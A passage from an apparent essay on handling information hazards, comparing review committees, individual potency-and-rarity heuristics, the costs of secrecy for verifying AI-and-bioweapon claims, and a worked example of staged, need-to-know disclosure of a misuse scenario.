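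A larger gap in the proposal is that the committee meets only when somebody wants to withhold something. A researcher who sees no danger would never call it, and the unilateralist's curse arises from such researchers. Navaie also gives no voting rule. If all members had to sign, one could block a restriction that the others thought essential.

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, recommends that each leading AI company set up a board drawn from its technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would look at the abstract of every planned paper and choose a few for full review. This comes closer to closing the first gap, because the board would catch the overconfident researcher. But staff might hesitate to oppose a paper that their bosses were keen to publish. An outside member, as on Navaie's committee, would have less to fear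 from objecting.

Navaie's procedure is also untested. He tried a scoring system on eight published papers, which shows that people can apply the scores but not that the committee would make good decisions. The procedure is designed for research studies, so someone who thinks of a misuse scenario outside a study has no committee to consult.

### A quick test for individuals

That person could start with a heuristic from *Information hazards: why you should care and what you can do*, a 2020 post by the research group Convergence Analysis. The post uses Bostrom's definition of an information hazard and suggests considering how potent and how rare the information is. Potency means how many people the information could affect, how badly and for how long. Rarity means how few others know it or will soon learn it.

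Information that is not potent is not a concern. If it is potent but widely known, like the fact that nuclear weapons are possible, secrecy achieves little and effort should go into practical barriers, such as controls on nuclear material. Only information that is both potent and rare requires careful thought about who should hear it. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* similarly warns against applying the label "information hazard" to a whole field, such as biological research.

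For the difficult cases, Convergence Analysis lists responses in rough order of severity. The finder could share everything, think longer, change the framing, share only some of the information, or tell only some people. More extreme options include abandoning the work, watching for others who might discover the same thing, and deleting notes. Starting with a cautious option usually leaves the others open.

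This test takes minutes and requires no institution, whereas Navaie's committee could take weeks. But it relies on one person's judgement, and it is especially hard to judge how rare an idea is because others who have had it may also be keeping quiet. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and at first vowed to tell nobody. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. If he had taken their silence to mean that they hadn't had the idea, he would have thought it much rarer than it was.

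The AI researcher Andrew Critch suggested a compromise in a 2017 podcast, quoted in a comment on the post. He would first tell three trusted people, give them a few days to think about the danger, and then gradually tell more people. He would do this even for an idea with a 1 percent chance of being catastrophic. If 100 people each released such an idea and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 percent.

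### The costs of keeping quiet

Unlike publication, secrecy can be reversed, which Wasil and colleagues count in its favour. But defenders cannot recover the time they lose while the information is kept secret.

#### Claims that nobody can check

Secrecy makes mistakes last longer, as the botulinum case showed. It also makes warnings about AI and biological weapons hard for outsiders to assess. A company may announce that its model could help an attacker but withhold the questions, the answers and the names of the pathogens involved. A sceptic can reasonably reply that the company has not shown the evidence for the most alarming part of its warning, and that it has an interest in making its product sound powerful or its safeguards sound necessary.

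Researchers have several ways to answer this without publishing dangerous instructions. They can report how they ran a test and how large the effect was, as Zhang and colleagues did for novices using AI. They can also use tasks that resemble the dangerous one, as in Hong's laboratory trial. A company can let outsiders assess its conclusion, as Anthropic did with MCNAIR. Navaie compares this to medicine, where companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and side effects. These answers work quite well for a general claim that AI helps novices, but less well for a claim that one particular plan is feasible, because the plan is the evidence.

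Independent checks are uncommon even when secrecy doesn't prevent them. In a pilot study of ten AI safety papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. He coded the papers alone, and because the sample is tiny, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28 percent.

#### Asking policymakers for trust

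A legislator may have to restrict a technology or spend public money on the basis of evidence that only a few people can see. A rough calculation shows why outside review matters. Suppose that one in five possible dangers is real. Companies call 90 percent of the real ones too dangerous to describe, but say the same about 30 percent of the others, through error or self-interest. When a legislator hears the claim, the chance that the danger is real is

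(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3),

or about 43 percent. If an independent reviewer reduces the false claims from 30 to 5 percent, the figure rises to 82 percent. The legislator has still seen none of the details. These inputs are invented, but the example shows that review can make a secret claim much more credible.

Review by a few cleared experts does not fully answer *The Progressive*'s complaint, because it cannot replace public debate. Officials can at least debate the costs and the proposed defence openly. They can also debate the danger itself if nobody can yet cause it, as with mirror bacteria.

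Navaie's signed record would make it riskier for a company to hide an embarrassing finding, such as a safeguard that failed a simple test. But the company could still describe the finding in vague categories and choose friendly reviewers, so the right to challenge the committee's membership is important.

#### Defenders left out and work done twice

Wasil and colleagues also worry that secrecy will prevent outside safety researchers from finding flaws and testing models. Managed access only helps people the organiser already knows about, so it would miss an engineer in another industry who has the answer.

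When findings are kept secret, separate groups may repeat the same work, including dangerous experiments. Wasil and colleagues propose that researchers deposit sensitive findings in a private, encrypted archive with a time stamp. By default, a paper would stay there until another team published something similar, and the first team could then show that it had made the finding earlier. The physicist Robert Hooke did much the same in the seventeenth century, when he published a discovery as an anagram.

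The archive protects some of the credit but does not prevent duplication, since a deposit is usually released because somebody else has repeated the work. It also suits scientific results better than misuse scenarios, because a second publication could add details that the first had left out. However, counting how often two deposits described the same idea would provide some of the first data on how quickly people rediscover hazardous ideas.

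### One decision from start to finish

Suppose an engineer thinks of a way to cause mass harm. An AI system would help with one step, and the attacker would also need a product from a specialist supplier. She writes a short note on paper instead of pasting the idea into a chatbot, because the company that runs the chatbot may keep a copy.

The possible harm is clearly large, so she first tries to find out how many people already know of the idea. She searches for each part separately, in general terms, and finds published accounts of two parts but nothing that combines them. Because others who had the idea may also have kept quiet, she assumes that perhaps three other people have had it.

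She then consults three people she trusts: one who knows the supplier's industry, one who works on AI security and one who has handled confidential reports. She asks them separately so that the first opinion does not influence the others. All three think the scenario is plausible. She had leaned slightly towards publishing a general warning, but two of them advise against it. Because four people may have the idea, a slight benefit does not justify acting alone, so she accepts the majority's view.

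Next she decides to tell the supplier first, as in the DNA-screening case, and also the AI developer and one official at the agency that oversees the supplier. Including her advisers, six people will know something. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11 percent.

She gives each of them only what they need:

| Recipient | What she tells them | What she leaves out |
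|---|---|---|
| Her three advisers | A summary in general words | The hardest step |
| The supplier | Which orders need a closer check | How AI would help |
| The AI developer | The kind of request its model should refuse | The product and the target |
| The official | How the parts fit together | Details the official does not need to judge the risk |

She keeps a record with the same five parts as Navaie's and sets a review date six months away. She will reconsider sooner if the idea leaks, someone publishes something similar, or a new AI model makes the hardest step much easier.

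After six months, the supplier has changed its checks but the developer has not replied. She asks the official to press the developer, and consults her advisers again, adding one person who has no stake in the earlier decision. They agree that publishing an account that describes the new check and omits the attack would do more good than harm, but only once the supplier's competitors have adopted the check too. She sets another date, three months later, to see whether they have. If the supplier had done nothing, publication would have left people exposed without a defence, so she would have taken the scenario to a second agency and allowed it less time.
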